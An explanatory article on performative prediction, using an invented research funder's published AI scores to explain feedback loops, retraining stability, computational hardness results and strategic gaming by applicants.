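# Performative prediction: how published AI assessments change the grants, papers, startups and products they assess

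## How an assessment can change what it assesses

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the outcome, or the data, that it is about. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. The name comes from machine learning, where *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formulated the problem mathematically. Economists and sociologists had worked on it under other names since the 1920s. It now matters to research funders, journals, investors and online shops because AI systems can score almost anything in text form, and the scores are easy to publish.

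Suppose a research funder receives several hundred proposals a year. Its AI evaluator (an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends) reads each proposal and scores it from 0 to 10. The score is a forecast of the rating that a panel of experts will give the project's achievements five years later, on the same scale. The evaluator is accurate if its scores come close to the panel's ratings. The funder publishes every score on its website. The scores' audience is the other funders, universities and journal editors who read them there.

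This funder is invented, but real cases are similar. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six openly available language models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model, averaged over ten runs, ranked the applications in an order that correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. That is weak, but human reviewers don't agree with each other much more. The model's average correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Some funders already let such systems decide. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a British cybersecurity call in which AI removed half of the applications before any human saw them. The organisers then agreed to reassess all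 of them, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

The applications in Yusuf's study had already been through review, so the correlations measure how well a model assesses proposals when nobody reacts to its scores. They don't show how well the same model would do once applicants and backers could see those scores.

### Three routes from the score to the outcome

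Applicants react to their scores. A group that received a 5 may run the pilot experiment it had skipped, or bring in a statistician. It may also add a table of risks because all of last year's winning applications had one. People who have not applied yet also move toward topics that have scored well.

Projects with higher scores also attract more money and attention. Suppose that two proposals are equally good, but the evaluator gives one an 8 and the other a 5 for no sound reason. The project with the 8 gets the larger grant, its university adds a doctoral student, and better postdocs apply. Feedback strength is how much the outcome changes when the published score changes by one unit. If it is 0.4 (a made-up figure), the 3-point gap in scores produces a 1.2-point gap in the panel's ratings, even though the proposals were equally good. A funder that checks its records will find that the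 project with the higher score had the better result, and may well conclude that its evaluator can tell good proposals from bad.

Then the funder retrains the evaluator, which means fitting it again on data produced while its previous version was in use. Suppose the evaluator gave the 8 because of a famous university's name on the front page. The new data contain a real correlation between famous names and good results, which the old scores partly created, and the new version will reproduce it. The data also have gaps, because the funder seldom finds out what the projects it turned down would have achieved. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes a similar problem for lenders whose records come to hold only the loans that their model approved.

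Human judgement alone can create such a loop. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two proposals on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and would spend its first year building a dataset; the other concerns English and already has its data. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing the readier project, the small language "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before". An evaluator trained on past grant results would probably learn that pattern and apply it to every proposal, whereas human panels at least differ from one another.

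### Predictions that come true and predictions that undo themselves

A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it more likely to come true, and self-negating if publishing it makes it less likely to. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each, with the medical team as the audience. A forecast that a patient has a high chance of dying can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up visits that keep the patient at home.

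Both effects distort the model's track record, in opposite directions. The forecast of death looks more accurate than it was. The forecast of readmission looks like a false alarm when it helps prevent the readmission, so a hospital that judged the model by its hit rate might switch it off.

The funder's scores can improve or weaken the projects they assess. A 3 that comes with reasons may lead the applicants to fix their design and end up with a project that deserves a 6, but the same 3 may scare off an industrial partner and leave them with a project that deserves a 2. The outcome depends on who sees the score, how early they see it, and how much they can do about it, so there is probably no general answer to whether AI scores are self-fulfilling.

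It is also hard to tell a self-fulfilling prediction from one that was simply right, because in both cases the outcome matches the forecast. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates them by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Lowering a teacher's high expectations of a pupil would worsen the pupil's results if those expectations had led to better teaching, but not if they only reflected the pupil's ability. A self-fulfilling prediction need not be false at the start. Biggs prefers "false or arbitrary", which fits the two equal proposals that scored 8 and 5. A funder could test for the effect most cleanly by altering some published scores at random and following the projects for five years, but few applicants would accept this.

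### Gaming and improvement

Applicants can react to a score by gaming it, which means changing what the evaluator sees without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that discovers that a model of students' success gives weight to the number of books at home, and buys books. The purchase raises the predictor without teaching the student anything. If the student then reads the books, the purchase becomes an improvement, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell gaming from improvement. In the funder's case, the table of risks is gaming if nobody on the project ever looks at it again, and the pilot experiment is improvement. Rewriting for clarity falls somewhere between, because it helps every reader judge the project but doesn't change the project itself.

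Kehrenberg and colleagues connect the bought books with Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but they warn against equating performative prediction with that law. When a navigation service sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, the road jams and the forecast turns out wrong, though no driver has manipulated anything. The 8 and the 5 above are similar, because neither applicant did anything and the audience alone made their results diverge.

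A score's effect on funding can also hide gaming by applicants. If an applicant games the evaluator into giving a proposal an 8, the proposal attracts the money that goes with an 8, and that money may make the project succeed. Good results from high-scoring projects are therefore weak evidence that applicants are not gaming the evaluator. Better evidence would come from having judges compare a proposal before and after its revision without knowing the score.

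### What publication adds to a private decision

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts from that distinction. But a private prediction can also alter events if somebody acts on it. In an example that Perdomo and colleagues use, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the borrower never sees the estimate. Likewise, a funder that scores applicants in secret and awards money by score will change what they achieve.

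Publishing an assessment can make it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932, sound and fairly liquid, that fails within two days because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. One depositor's private doubt would have done no harm, but a queue in the street makes the doubt common knowledge. Even a depositor who trusts the bank then has a reason to withdraw, since the others may sink it. Similarly, a university that likes a project but needs a second backer may turn it down after a published score of 3, because it expects every possible second backer to have seen the score.

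Imitation adds to this effect. Biggs describes a bank run as a chain in which the first depositor withdraws, the next takes that withdrawal as a sign of insolvency and also withdraws, and the third then sees two signs. Backers of research can imitate each other in the same way. If a foundation funds a project because it scored an 8, a company that sees both the score and the funding may count two endorsements, although both come from one judgement.

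Publishing scores also shows applicants what to aim for. When scores are private, applicants have to guess what the evaluator rewards from a few acceptances and rejections. Once several hundred scores are public, anyone with access to the corresponding proposals can work out which features go with high scores, and an applicant with a language model can do it in an afternoon. But publication also lets outsiders check the evaluator for errors and bias, which they cannot do when scores are private.

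### From economic forecasts to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes what it forecasts. One of Morgenstern's illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty foresees it, Holmes decides to get off earlier, Moriarty foresees that too, and the reasoning never ends. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

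Merton was more interested in prejudice than in banks. In his account, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they expected them to break strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs, and the unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events. His evidence against the unionists' reading was a real instance of Biggs's counterfactual, since Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had let Black workers in.

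The investor George Soros based his view of financial markets on a similar idea, which he called reflexivity. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) explains that people in a market try both to understand it and to profit from it, and that each activity disturbs the other because their views help to make the facts that the views are about. A belief about how markets work changes how people invest, and so changes the markets, whereas a belief about whether it is raining does not affect the weather. Simon had looked for a forecast that would still be correct after it was published, while Soros concluded that reflexive situations are uncertain in a way that probabilities do not capture, though both could be right about different cases.

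Sociologists then applied the idea to economics itself. Michel Callon held that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy", taking this sense of "perform" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that saying "I apologize" does something rather than reporting it. The best-known case is the pricing of options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, the year the standard pricing theory appeared. They conclude that the theory succeeded because traders used it and the market changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. Using a model can also undermine its own assumptions. MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity in their paper *Counterperformativity*,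 and use the idea to analyse how finance operates and what kind of knowledge mathematical models provide.

Machine learning came to this problem late. Its theory assumed that the process generating the data stays the same whatever model is in use, and engineers retrained their models when the data drifted. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Repeated retraining may then settle on a model that best fits the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note two changes from the older economics that matter for the funder. Economists had worried about one forecast for the whole economy, whereas a predictive model makes a separate prediction for each person or project. The inputs can also now change as well as the outcomes, so the theory covers both proposals that applicants rewrite and projects that money improves.

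### What the evidence has to settle

Whether people change their behaviour in response to an assessment is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between applicants and audiences. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) grades the influence of economic theories, and the same grades can be applied to scores. At the weakest level, people use the theory. At the next, using it has some effect. At the strongest, using it makes the world more like the theory describes. A survey showing that investors read AI scores is evidence of only the weakest level. Showing that a score is self-fulfilling requires evidence that outcomes moved toward it.

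If behaviour does respond, the feedback loop may or may not settle. In the example of the two equal proposals, the gap was 3 points and the feedback strength was 0.4, so their results differ by 1.2 points. An evaluator retrained on those results puts 1.2 points between the next such pair. After another retraining the gap is 0.48 points, and the original mistake gradually disappears. With a feedback strength of 1, the gap would stay at 3 points, and above 1 it would grow until it reached the ends of the scale. This arithmetic makes two unlikely assumptions: that the funder sees every project's result, and that applicants do nothing in the meantime.

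A feedback loop between scores and outcomes can settle in a bad state. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause, but that these predictions may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, an evaluator might give every project an even chance of success, and backers might respond by spreading their money so thinly that each project does have an even chance. The forecasts would be right on average every year but useless for choosing between projects. A match between scores and results therefore cannot show whether a score still tracks quality, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the score. Checking that requires a measure of quality that the score has not influenced, such as ratings from reviewers who have never seen the score.

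## Mathematical results on whether a stable state exists

The 1954 replies to Morgenstern, by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani, use a short proof that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Simon had elections in mind, where a forecast can change the vote because some voters desert a candidate who looks safe and others switch to one who looks likely to win.

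Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version of the proof that can be drawn on paper. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square from 0 to 100%, and the actual result runs up the side on the same scale. Forecasts come true on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Another line, from the left edge to the right edge, shows the result that each forecast would lead to. If this line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it has to touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast comes true. For example, if a candidate's share of the vote were 78% minus 0.3 times the forecast share (made-up numbers), a forecast of 70% would lead to a result of 57% and a forecast of 50% would lead to 63%, but a forecast of 60% would lead to 60%.

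A funder with several hundred proposals publishes several hundred forecasts at once, and one project's score may affect another project's result. Some self-consistent set of scores still exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the pencil argument to any number of dimensions. There may be several such sets, just as a bank may survive if its depositors expect it to survive and fail if they expect it to fail. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding a self-consistent set, or any reason to think that the scores in it rank the proposals well.

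### Stable and optimal evaluators

Perdomo and colleagues base their theory on the distribution map, a rule that assigns to each possible evaluator the data that would arise if the funder used it: which proposals come in, what they look like and how the projects turn out. The map doesn't depend on which evaluators were used before. The same evaluator must therefore produce the same kind of data in 2027 and in 2037, so the basic theory can't represent a university that has grown rich from ten years of high scores.

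Write Err(A, B) for the average error of evaluator A on the data that arise when the funder uses evaluator B. The main definitions are then short:

- Retraining replaces the current evaluator B with whichever evaluator A makes Err(A, B) smallest.
- An evaluator S is performatively stable if Err(S, S) ≤ Err(A, S) for every other evaluator A. Retraining S gives back S.
- An evaluator O is performatively optimal if Err(O, O) ≤ Err(A, A) for every other evaluator A.

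The funder can check stability from its own records by refitting the evaluator and seeing whether anything changes. To check optimality, it would have to know what data other evaluators would have produced, which its records don't contain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data give the funder no reason to change the evaluator, even if a better one exists.

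Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Their example can be recast as a funding decision, with invented numbers. A project's chance of success starts at 62% if its proposal includes a pilot study and 38% if it doesn't. Publishing a forecast above 50% raises that chance by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%, and publishing one below 50% lowers it by the same fraction. The evaluator chooses a single number of points, which it adds to 50% to forecast proposals with a pilot and subtracts from 50% to forecast the others.

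If nobody saw the forecasts, the right number would be 12, which gives forecasts of 62% and 38%. Publishing those forecasts moves the true success rates to 65% and 35%, so retraining changes the number to 15, then to 15.75, and it settles at 16. The funder then forecasts 66% and 34%, which match the true rates. This evaluator is stable, but the optimal number is 24. An evaluator that uses 24 forecasts 74% and 26% when the true rates are 68% and 32%, so every forecast is 6 points too extreme. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable evaluator's, at 0.2212 compared with 0.2244, because the exaggerated forecasts push the success rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

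Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" in this literature refers only to forecasting error, and the projects without a pilot do slightly worse under the optimal evaluator (32% succeed) than under the stable one (34%). The distinction did not arise in 1954, because Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that a forecaster could predict perfectly in private. If a published forecast can match its outcome exactly, no other forecast can have a lower error. A machine-learning model usually makes errors even at its best, so making the world easier to predict can reduce its error.

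### When retraining converges

Retraining settled in the pilot-study example because the feedback was weak. The general condition of Perdomo and colleagues is

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the evaluator's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one into the other if each were a heap of sand. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the error can change as a data point moves, and so how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the parameters. A larger value means the error is less smooth. Curvature is how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so when it is high, the data determine the evaluator's parameters more tightly.

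The proof takes two evaluators whose parameters are a distance *d* apart and bounds the distance between them after retraining. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity times *d*, so the slopes of the error differ by at most the smoothness times that amount. Dividing by the curvature bounds how far the best fit can move, so the retrained evaluators are at most *d* times the ratio apart. If the ratio is below 1, every round brings them closer, and all starting points lead to the same stable evaluator. For a single score and squared error, smoothness and curvature are both 2 and cancel, so the ratio equals the feedback strength. The earlier arithmetic with two equal proposals was a special case of this result.

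With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance from the stable evaluator to less than a thousandth of its starting value. With a ratio of 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds. An online shop could retrain 66 times in a few months, but a funder that waits five years for each set of results would need 330 years.

The theorem needs all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the error measure is a straight line in the parameter and so has no curvature. Its lowest point is at one end of the range, and even a slight change of sign in the data moves that point to the other end. Retraining then jumps back and forth forever, however weak the feedback is. Retraining also may not converge if the ratio is 1 or more. The theorem also assumes that the funder fits its evaluator to the whole distribution of possible data. For limited samples, Perdomo and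 colleagues' result requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features, and no funder has that many.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that the distance between a stable evaluator and an optimal one is at most twice the sensitivity, times the speed at which the error changes with the data, divided by the curvature. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak. When feedback is strong, the limit is too loose to be of much use, and *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) describes stable solutions as potentially "drastically suboptimal".

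### An outcome that jumps

The pencil argument needs a line without breaks, but many real decisions have cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off get extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues had already reduced this kind of case to its simplest form. Suppose a funder gives one forecast between 0 and 1 for all projects and mentors them if the forecast is at most 1/2. Every project succeeds (outcome 1) with mentoring and fails (outcome 0) without it.

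When the forecast is 0 (failure), the projects get mentoring and succeed. Retraining then changes the forecast to 1 (success), so the mentoring stops and the projects fail. Retraining changes the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No single forecast is stable, because a stable forecast would have to match the outcome it produces, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

The funder could choose its forecast at random, using 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Each forecast would be as wrong as possible, so the average squared error would be 1. Half the outcomes would be successes and half failures, and a constant forecast of 1/2 on the same data would have an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore not stable, because the funder can see from its records that 1/2 would have done better.

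An even mixture of the forecasts 0.50 and 0.51 comes much closer to being stable. A forecast of 0.50 leads to success and a forecast of 0.51 leads to failure, so the data are again half successes and half failures. The best constant forecast is still 1/2, with an error of 0.25, and the mixture's error is only slightly higher, at 0.25505. The funder can shrink this difference by moving the higher forecast closer to 1/2, so the mixture can be made stable up to an arbitrarily small error.

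A constant forecast of 1/2 is performatively optimal here, with an error of 0.25. Under this forecast every project is mentored and succeeds, while under the mixture half of them fail. The two policies have practically the same forecasting error, so the theory's measure of success does not distinguish them.

### How hard it is to find a stable evaluator

Retraining can fail once the ratio reaches 1, but a better procedure might still find a stable evaluator where one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, typically guaranteed by an argument like Brouwer's, but finding it seems to require a very long search. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing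 only their own. A fast general method for finding stable evaluators would also find Nash equilibria fast, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

The result is strong because it holds under ordinary assumptions, namely squared error and data that shift linearly as the parameters change. It also applies almost as soon as the ratio passes 1. If the funder will accept an approximation error of 0.001, the hard cases begin by a ratio of about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for ratios that exceed 1 by a much smaller margin, so only a narrow range of ratios separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

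One of their constructions shows why the problem is hard. It uses any continuous rule T that turns one set of parameters into another, and a population whose reaction to an evaluator with parameters *x* makes retraining return 0.99*x* + 0.01T(*x*). Most of the reaction confirms the current evaluator, which keeps the ratio close to 1. But the retrained evaluator equals the old one only if T(*x*) = *x*, so finding a stable evaluator means finding a fixed point of T, and T can be chosen to make that very hard.

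This hardness result depends on the belief that PPAD problems have no fast solution, but another result of Anagnostides and colleagues does not. It covers a funder who doesn't know how people will react and can find out only by using an evaluator and refitting it on the results. In the worst case, any procedure then needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a crude approximation. The two results rule out a general method that works without some knowledge of how people respond, but a funder could still succeed in a particular case, because real applicants and backers presumably respond in less contrived ways than a population built to encode a puzzle.

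The proof that finding a stable evaluator is PPAD-complete does not use the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm does not speed up hard problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large. For the same reason, it probably does not make stable evaluators easier to find. A proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve, would make PPAD problems easy too. That question was still open in December, when Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, that nobody would settle it in his lifetime.

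Two entries in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an internal OpenAI model, bear on the subject more directly. One is a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". PCP theorems are tools for proving that even approximate solutions are hard to find, so this result points towards more hardness. The other is a set of much faster algorithms for stochastic games, which weakens a side result by Anagnostides and colleagues as evidence of difficulty. They had shown in January that, under certain other measures of distance between evaluators, finding a stable evaluator precisely is at least as hard as solving such a game, even when retraining always brings evaluators closer together. The main theorem is unaffected, and so is the lower bound on trials, which doesn't depend on computing speed.

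### Mixing several evaluators

The mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 suggests an approach for cases where no stable point exists or where one is hard to find. Farina and Perdomo prove that this approach always works, using no-regret learning, a family of methods that update a model after every observation. The regret after T rounds is the total error of the models used, minus the total error of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. With a no-regret method, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the data are, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model.

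The theorem is that if the funder picks at random, with equal chances, from all the evaluators that such a method has produced, the mixture is stable up to the average regret. Low regret means that no single evaluator would have done much better on the data collected. Those data came from people's reactions to the evaluators in the mixture, so they are a fair sample of what the mixture produces. The proof doesn't depend on how people react, so it holds even if a small change in the evaluator causes a large change in their reactions. The theorem also covers competing funders that each have an evaluator, as well as data that depend on the whole history of past scores, which the memoryless distribution map leaves out.

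If the error has enough curvature, retraining becomes a no-regret method when the funder fits each new evaluator to all the data so far instead of only the latest round. In the mentoring example, starting from 0, the first eight forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7. (After the starting 0, Farina and Perdomo's formula puts the terms that differ from 1/2 below it, but their own rule puts them above it. The limit is the same.) The mixture of the first ten forecasts has an average error 0.19 above that of the best constant forecast. After a hundred rounds the difference is about 0.025. As with ordinary retraining, a shop can get through that many rounds quickly, but a funder with five-year rounds would need 500 years.

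The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness result, because that result is about finding a single stable evaluator. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to find, but players who each follow a no-regret method easily reach a looser equilibrium that holds only on average over their joint play.

The looseness matters a great deal for a single applicant. Applicants respond to the score they receive and never see the mixture. Two identical projects may get 0.50 and 0.51 because the funder happened to draw different evaluators. The one with 0.50 gets a mentor and succeeds, and the other fails. Both forecasts were wrong by about half the scale, and the results differ only because of the draw. Stability guarantees only that no single evaluator would have fitted the data better, averaged over all applicants, so the funder has no reason to retrain. It does not guarantee an applicant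 an accurate score or the same treatment as an equal competitor. The stability also depends on the random draw, and would disappear if the funder kept just one of the evaluators.

### What the scores settle on

None of these theorems describes the scores in a stable state. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets further by assuming more about how outcomes arise. In this model, the expected outcome of a project is

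*a* × quality + *b* × score,

where *a* is the weight of quality (Hardt's "stable signal") and *b* is the feedback strength. The best forecast under squared error is the expected outcome, so retraining sets each new score to *a* × quality + *b* × old score. The scores stop changing when the score equals *a* × quality + *b* × score, which gives

score = *a* × quality ÷ (1 − *b*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, scores settle at twice the quality. A project of quality 3 that starts with a score of 3 moves to 4.5, then 5.25, then about 5.6, and approaches 6. Its results then match its score, but half of them come from the score itself. The ranking is still correct because every project's score is twice its quality. The starting scores don't affect the final ones, since each round halves the remaining difference. A negative *b* describes self-negating scores. With *b* = −0.5, they swing above and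 below two thirds of quality before settling there.

With *b* = 1.2, the same project's score goes from 3 to 6.6 and then to 10.9, and the scores diverge. If scores and outcomes were both capped at 10, every project of positive quality would end up with a 10 on both. Like the even-chance forecasts described earlier, these scores would be stable and accurate but would not help a funder choose between projects. Without a cap, the formula still gives a stable state for *b* = 1.2, in which each project's score is −5 times its quality. This state is also accurate, but the best projects get the lowest scores. Retraining moves the scores away from this state, but a funder could still reach it by calculating the stable scores and adopting them directly.

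Hardt's remedy is to penalise large scores. The funder minimises the squared error plus a penalty rate times the square of the score. The new score is then (*a* × quality + *b* × old score) ÷ (1 + penalty rate), and the scores settle at *a* × quality ÷ (1 + penalty rate − *b*). With *b* = 1.2 and a penalty rate of 1, that is 1.25 times quality. Engineers normally add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty damps the feedback. It also makes the forecasts less accurate. A project of quality 3 gets a score of 3.75 and an outcome of 7.5, so every forecast is half of what it should be. The projects still rank in the same order, which may be all that a funder with a fixed budget needs.

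Anagnostides and colleagues object that extra penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. This doesn't happen in Hardt's model when *b* is the same for every project, because the penalty rescales all scores by the same factor. Hardt also shows that, for any such positive *b*, rescaling the scores to the same overall size after each round works as well as a penalty.

These results are much more favorable than the hardness theorem, although both allow for strong feedback. The theorem's hard cases have many parameters that affect one another and must stay within fixed bounds. In Hardt's basic model, each project's outcome depends only on its own score, and the scores have no bounds, so a single division gives the stable point.

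The model assumes that the evaluator's scores can change which proposals people submit, but not the quality that a given text indicates. If high scores for a topic attract ten times as many proposals on it, the best score for each proposal stays the same, provided the evaluator is flexible enough to fit each kind of proposal separately. Gaming breaks the assumption about quality, because a table of risks indicates less about a proposal once everyone adds one. Economists and computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification.

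### When feedback differs between projects

Projects probably do not all respond equally to their scores. A salaried mathematician who needs little equipment gains little from a high score, while a laboratory project may need the staff and equipment that a high score attracts. Hardt allows the feedback strength *b* to differ between items, and the formula still applies to each item separately. Suppose the mathematics project has a stable component (*a* × quality) of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while the laboratory project has a stable component of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5. The first scores equal the stable components.

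| | Mathematics project | Laboratory project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable component | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback strength | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First score | 1 | 0.8 |
| After one retraining | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| After two | 1.24 | 1.4 |
| After three | 1.248 | 1.5 |
| Final score | 1.25 | 1.6 |

The mathematics project is the better of the two, but from the second retraining onward it scores lower than the other project. Both final scores exactly match the outcomes they produce, since 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6, so an audit that compared scores with results would find no error. This happens even though the projects don't affect each other, nobody has gamed the scores, and the feedback is weak enough for every convergence theorem to apply.

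Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the score is for. An editor or hiring committee that treats it as a measure of quality will draw the wrong conclusion. A funder that wants the largest total result might be right to favour the laboratory project, because that project benefits more from attention. But to judge this, the funder needs to know *b* itself, since the final score mixes quality with responsiveness.

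A penalty helps here too, and in this example any penalty above 0.7 puts the projects in the right order. With a penalty of 1, the scores settle at about 0.556 for the mathematics project and 0.533 for the laboratory project. A larger penalty brings the ratio of the two scores closer to the ratio of the stable components, but it also pushes the scores further below the outcomes. The funder therefore has to choose between accurate scores and scores that rank the projects by quality.

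The funder could also try to measure *b*. Researchers have done so for a feedback loop in house prices, but for most published scores nobody has. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough. Each change in a score is *b* times the previous change, so dividing a change by the previous one gives *b*. The laboratory project's score rose by 0.4 and then by 0.2, which gives 0.5. The mathematics project's score rose by 0.2 and then by 0.04, which gives 0.2. Subtracting *b* times the first score from the second score gives the stable component, which is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the laboratory project and 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 for the mathematics project. (With a penalty, the funder then has to multiply both the measured *b* and the stable component by 1 + penalty.) This works better before the scores settle, because later changes are so small that noise in the data can hide them.

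The method fails if anything else changes between the rounds, as Hardt points out. Suppose a new proof technique raises the mathematics project's stable component from 1 to 1.05 before the second retraining, a plausible change when rounds are five years apart. The project's score then goes from 1 to 1.2 to 1.29, and the funder divides 0.09 by 0.2 and gets a feedback strength of 0.45 instead of the actual 0.2. It would conclude that the stable component is 0.75, and therefore that the laboratory project was better.

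## Economic models of applicants who adapt to a score

Hardt's model of retraining leaves out gaming. Research on strategic classification models it by assuming that applicants change a proposal only when the change is worth more to them than the money and effort it requires. An evaluator that knows how much each change requires can then predict who will change what and choose its rule accordingly.

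*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models applicants' adaptation as a game. The evaluator first publishes a rule and commits to it. Each applicant then reads the rule and can spend effort or money to change the features it depends on. Applicants want to pass without spending too much. The evaluator wants its decisions to match the quality each applicant had before the change, so every change counts as gaming in this model.

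### A pass mark that applicants can reach

Suppose the funder wants to support projects with a quality of 7 or more, and a proposal's score equals the project's quality unless the applicant games it. A pass is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point of score costs 0.5. If the funder announces a pass mark of 7, a group whose project has a quality of 6 will spend 0.5 to gain 1. A group at 5 breaks even, and below that a pass costs more than it is worth. Every group at 5 or above can therefore pass without a loss.

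If the funder raises the mark to 9, it picks exactly the projects it would have picked if gaming were impossible. Applicants never gain from buying more than 2 points, so those with a quality of 7 or more pass and the rest give up. But some groups that were good enough to begin with have to spend to reach the mark. A group with a quality of 8 has to spend 0.5, and a group with a quality of 7 has to spend 1, which is all that the pass is worth.

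Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the least that a qualified applicant would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified applicants. They prove that any rule more accurate than the ordinary pass mark also has a higher social burden, provided that better-looking applications always cost more to produce. If qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the example gives these figures:

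| Pass mark | Lowest quality that passes | Wrong decisions (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 9 | 7 | 0% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 0.75 |

Raising the mark from 8 to 9 removes as many errors as raising it from 7 to 8, but adds three times as much to the burden. Milli and colleagues think most institutions should choose a mark between the naive one and the most accurate one.

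Retraining happens to lead to such a compromise. With a mark of 7, the proposals that score exactly 7 all come from projects with qualities between 5 and 7, so they do badly, and retraining raises the mark slightly. Applicants then raise their scores to meet it. The mark stops rising at 8, where half of the proposals that score exactly 8 are good, so rejecting them all would no longer reduce the error. Every mark from 8 to 9 is performatively stable, but only 9 is performatively optimal. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result and consider the lower burden on applicants an advantage of the other stable marks.

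*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what qualified applicants actually spend. At a mark of 10, this is 0.33 on average, the same as at a mark of 9. The social burden at a mark of 10 is more than twice as high because it includes the groups with qualities from 7 to 8, who give up and spend nothing.

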